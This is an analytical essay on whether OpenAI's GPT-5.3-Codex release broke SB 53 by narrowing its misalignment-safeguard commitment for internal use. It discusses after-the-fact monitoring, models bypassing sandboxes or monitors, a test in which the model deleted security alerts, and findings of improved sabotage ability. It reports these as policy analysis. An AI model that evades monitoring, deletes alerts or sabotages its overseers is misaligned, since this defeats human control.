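A company can also narrow a commitment without rewriting it, by saying that it always meant the commitment more narrowly than readers thought. OpenAI did this on 5 February 2026, the day it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It said in a note in the model's safety report that one of its promised safeguards applied to fewer models than the commitment's wording suggested. The Midas Project alleged that the release had broken SB 53, which had been in force for five weeks, and OpenAI denied it. California has announced no finding, so an assessor would have to start from the documents.

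### What OpenAI promised and what it had in place

The promise comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. For such a model, OpenAI required three kinds of protection:

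- security controls
- safeguards against misuse, for use outside the company
- safeguards against misalignment, for "large-scale internal deployment"

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third requirement therefore covers the danger the model itself poses while OpenAI's own staff use it.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level in cybersecurity, according to its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of the company's three cyber tests. In one test, the model broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with eight for its predecessor.

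OpenAI described its safeguards against misuse in detail. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, built a system that checked conversations in real time and could block answers, and set up a process for restricting suspicious accounts. It had much less in place for internal use. About five months earlier, it had begun monitoring its staff's use of such models, but the monitoring reviewed the models' actions only afterwards. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which the company explains why its safeguards are sufficient.

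In the disputed note, OpenAI says it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous. It says it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

### The allegation and the answer

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, contrasted this passage with the card's introduction, where OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards associated with a High rating. The group also argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. The group said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

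*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The company said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such autonomy.

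Several critics, including Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the framework was clear. Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the company's explanations unconvincing. Their agreement is useful evidence of how informed readers understood the text, but not of what OpenAI's staff knew.

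### Which document was legally binding?

SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking "its own frontier AI framework", so an assessor must first identify that document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is described in its text as the company's framework under the act, but OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, almost four months after the release. Neither the framework nor the announcement specifies which document was the company's framework under the act in February.

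The Preparedness Framework is most likely the binding document. The act required a published framework from 1 January, and OpenAI answered the allegation by arguing about the Preparedness Framework's wording. If a different document had been binding, OpenAI could more simply have said so. This is only an inference, because the company may also have wanted to defend its voluntary policy.

Archived copies of OpenAI's website and its correspondence with the state would probably settle whether this framework was the binding one. If another document was binding, the charge of breaking the framework would fail unless that document contained or incorporated the same safeguard. If OpenAI had no other framework, denying that this one was binding would mean admitting that it had not published the framework the act requires, which would also be a violation.

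### What the words require

OpenAI set out its requirements in a table. The requirement for misalignment safeguards is in the safeguards column and does not mention autonomy. The phrase "in conjunction with" is in the next column, which describes risks. There OpenAI warned that a model with long-range autonomy that could bypass sandboxes or monitoring might also undermine the company's control of every other risk.

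OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". If each safeguard addresses a risk in the neighbouring column, the safeguard against misalignment presumably addresses the risk that depends on autonomy. This argument is reasonable, and stronger than the critics admit. The word "guidelines" also suggests some flexibility, although the item begins with "Require".

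Reading the framework as a whole favours the critics. An appendix listed several ways for OpenAI to establish that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including showing that the model lacks autonomous capability. That option would be almost useless if the safeguards never applied to models without that capability. Elsewhere, OpenAI listed a misalignment report as a potential response to long-range autonomy in a model rated High in any category. OpenAI's reading makes the cybersecurity requirement largely repeat that response. The company could answer that a "potential response" is weaker than a requirement, so the cybersecurity requirement still added something.

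The strict reading is therefore better, but a court might find the wording ambiguous. If it resolved the ambiguity against OpenAI as the drafter, OpenAI was required to apply the safeguards. The fair notice rule might still prevent a penalty, but OpenAI's note makes that defence harder. The company accepted that its wording "could give the impression" that any model rated High needed the safeguards, so it was aware of the strict reading by the day of the release.

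### Did the duty apply to this model?

Even on the strict reading, OpenAI might have two arguments. First, it could say that it treated the model as High only out of caution, and that voluntary caution did not trigger a duty. OpenAI does not appear to have argued this publicly, and it would fit poorly with chief executive Sam Altman's statement, reported by Fortune (2026), that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Second, OpenAI could argue that it never decided to apply the High requirements as a whole. The company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and recommends safeguards, should have a written decision on the rating, and OpenAI's position would be stronger if that document showed the group had made no such decision.

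The other possible defence is that internal use was not "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. The duty concerns use inside the company, so the date of the public release matters less than the public argument suggests. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the Codex team used early versions to debug training, manage deployment and diagnose test results. The model was clearly doing important internal work, but we cannot tell from the statement how many people or agents were involved.

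Usage logs would show how widely the model had been used before its release. The safeguard might not yet have been required if only a small team had used it. But if many research teams had been running the model for weeks, the breach could have begun before the release, and SB 53 would cover any part of the breach that occurred on or after 1 January.

### Did OpenAI have good grounds to say the model lacked autonomy?

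The model's autonomy matters under either reading. On OpenAI's reading, whether the safeguards applied depends on it. On the strict reading, OpenAI could still have met the requirement by showing that the model was not autonomous enough to cause severe harm. But the appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy as evidence, and OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust ones.

The card contains evidence both for and against long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. But the security company Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. In other tests, Irregular had to restart it, often because it had given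 up or had asked for hints despite instructions not to. Working for a long time doesn't show that a model can complete a serious attack alone, which OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires.

The most awkward point for OpenAI is that it handled two uncertainties differently. Because it could not rule out High cyber capability, it assumed the model had it. It also had no reliable way to measure autonomy, but there it concluded from weaker tests that the model was not autonomous enough. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI should have assumed the worst in both cases. The framework did not clearly require that for autonomy, which OpenAI had classed as a subject for further research. Even so, OpenAI should be able to explain why it treated the two differently.

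An assessor would ask for the proxy test results, any thresholds staff set in advance, and the advisory group's reasons. Results far below a threshold set before testing would support OpenAI. If staff picked the tests after seeing the scores, or the group had warned that the tests were inadequate, OpenAI's conclusion would look unreasonable.

### When did OpenAI adopt its reading?

OpenAI had plenty of warning that the question would arise. In November 2025, it predicted in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". The following month, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company was planning as though each new model could reach that level. The article also noted that models could work on their own for longer.

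The company therefore had about two months to amend the framework, as SB 53 would have allowed. If it had done so before the release, critics could have attacked the change but would have had a much weaker case that the release was illegal. The note in the system card is not an obvious substitute for an amendment, because OpenAI presented it as an explanation of the old text and left rewriting the framework for later.

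None of this shows when OpenAI's staff first read the requirement as depending on autonomy, but launch checklists, drafts of the card and the advisory group's records could. A plan from the autumn that applied the same reading would be strong evidence of honesty. A checklist that called for misalignment safeguards until somebody deleted them in January would suggest that staff knew the rule and changed it because they could not comply in time. The assessor should also find out who "recently realized" that the wording was a problem, and what they advised.

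The state may already have another useful record. California law requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, but if one covered GPT-5.3-Codex, an investigator with access could compare what OpenAI told the state with what it told the public.

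### How hard did OpenAI try?

OpenAI wrote "require" in its framework, so effort alone would not excuse a missing safeguard. Effort is still relevant to whether the company's finding about autonomy was reasonable and to the size of any penalty.

For the inward yardstick, OpenAI's work against misuse is the natural comparison. The company had spent months on misuse safeguards for the same launch, and testers had spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat them. Its monitor for customers could block a request at once, but its monitoring of the models its own staff used could not stop anything. Ten months after naming long-range autonomy as a research subject, it still had no robust test for it. OpenAI gave the plausible explanation that misuse was the most immediate danger at this level of capability. Requests for staff and computing power would show whether managers had also denied the autonomy work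 the resources it needed. If they had provided those resources and the science was hard, the lack of a test would be only weak evidence of bad faith.

Comparing OpenAI with other developers gives a mixed result. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day with a separate report of about 50 pages on sabotage risk, so a comparable developer had been able to address that risk in detail. But Noam Brown of OpenAI criticised Anthropic for using improvised methods to decide on its release, and Mowshowitz agreed. If no leading developer had a reliable test, OpenAI's lack of one was not unusual, but its decision to publish so little about how it reached its conclusion is harder to defend.

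### Signs of good and bad faith

| Sign | Public evidence | What an assessor still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candour | Favourable: OpenAI published the weakness of its internal monitoring and its lack of a robust autonomy test. | Any known weaknesses that it left out |
| Caution | Mixed: it assumed High cyber capability without proof, but did not assume autonomy. | The advisory group's reasons for the difference |
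| Timing | Unfavourable: the public first saw the narrower reading on release day. | Earlier plans, checklists and drafts |
| Authority of safety staff | Unclear: the advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate decides and can act without it. | Written objections and the replies |
| Commercial pressure | Unknown | When managers fixed the release date, and whether any result could have moved it |

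OpenAI's candour deserves some weight. Outsiders could make this allegation only because the company had published so much of the evidence, and a company that wanted to hide a breach could have written a vaguer card. But a company can also disclose a problem to prepare a defence, and the public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI did.

### Would a breach be minor?

If the safeguard was due, the next question is whether omitting it defeated its purpose, which is to stop a model from escaping control inside the company. The framework lists monitoring that reviews a model's actions afterwards as one possible safeguard. Such monitoring can help staff find a problem, and OpenAI said its monitoring suggested that this model had little tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI had concluded that its own monitoring was inadequate for this purpose, and a model skilled at hacking could do serious damage before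 anyone read the logs.

In one cyber test, GPT-5.3-Codex showed the kind of skill that the safeguard was meant to contain. It found a key in a log, used the key to enter the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts. Its assigned task was to attack the network, so this is not evidence of misalignment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it. Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to cause harm.

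A breach during large-scale use would therefore probably not be minor. It could be minor if the model had worked only in sealed environments with few permissions, since those limits would have provided much of the missing protection. Access records would show whether it had, and monitoring records would show how long reviews took and how much use they missed. The July attack on Hugging Face involved later models, so it is not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

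### What the good faith defence covers

SB 53's good faith defence applies only to statements, so it does not cover the charge that OpenAI broke its framework. There are two statements to consider.

The first is the system card's announcement that OpenAI was "activating the associated safeguards". Someone who read only the introduction could think that all of them were in place, but a later note made clear that they were not, so OpenAI can argue that the card as a whole was not misleading. The second is the spokesperson's statement that the company was confident of its compliance. The statement was partly an opinion, but it implied that OpenAI had some basis for its confidence.

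If either statement was materially misleading, OpenAI would need to show that it had acted honestly and reasonably. An opinion written before the release and based on the test results would help show both. The defence would fail if the people who approved the statement knew that the advisory group or the company's lawyers had concluded that the safeguards were due. It might also fail if they had not checked.

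### Possible outcomes

| What the records show | Likely result | Maximum penalty under SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another document without the safeguard was binding. | No breach of the framework, though a claim over misleading statements could remain | $1 million for each such statement |
| Internal use was small, or OpenAI had sound evidence that the model lacked autonomy. | No breach, and the statements were probably accurate | None |
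| The safeguard was due, but OpenAI had honestly and reasonably read the text differently. | A breach, with a strong argument for a low penalty or none | $1 million, unless fair notice rules it out |
| Staff knew that the safeguard was due, and the company released the model anyway. | A serious breach, with no good faith defence for statements by people who knew | $1 million for the breach and $1 million for each misleading statement |

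A court that found one breach and two misleading statements could impose at most $3 million. The statute leaves open whether each day counts as a separate breach. If it does, the 112 days between the release and the publication of the new framework would raise the maximum for the breach alone to $112 million. Mowshowitz thought that avoiding a fine in the low millions would not justify delaying the release by even a day.

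The public record does not show which row is correct. It supports an investigation, because the strict reading is the better one and OpenAI accepted that its internal monitoring fell short of what a Safeguards Report would need, but not a finding that the company broke the law or acted in bad faith.

### What happened afterwards

In February, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Since then, no enforcement action over this release appears to have become public. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a separate matter.

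OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, has no equivalent of the disputed safeguard. It keeps almost the same definition of High cyber capability, now called Tier 2, but promises only "appropriate" mitigations. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, and says it covers internal use only "in some cases". If the Preparedness Framework was binding until then, an assessor should ask whether OpenAI published a justification for leaving the safeguard out. OpenAI's announcement explained the purpose of the new framework but did not mention the safeguard.

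The dispute returned in July, after the attack on Hugging Face. In an article on whether the models involved had reached OpenAI's highest risk level, Nolan (2026) still listed the misalignment safeguard among the protections that a High rating was supposed to trigger. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that the models had reportedly worked alone for days. He asked where the safeguards were now, since OpenAI had said in February that a model with both abilities would need them. A spokesperson said OpenAI was conducting a thorough review and would publish what it learned.

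According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August that SB 53 should go further in regulating AI, though one expert thought this might also hold back its competitors. OpenAI has also strengthened its own monitoring since the release. For its later Astra model, it said it monitored all agentic uses for misalignment, including during training and testing, and that its security response could interrupt dangerous activity. This does not prove that the same system was practical in February. An assessor could check the engineering records to find out when OpenAI was first able to build it, and whether anyone had proposed doing so before GPT-5.3-Codex went into use.
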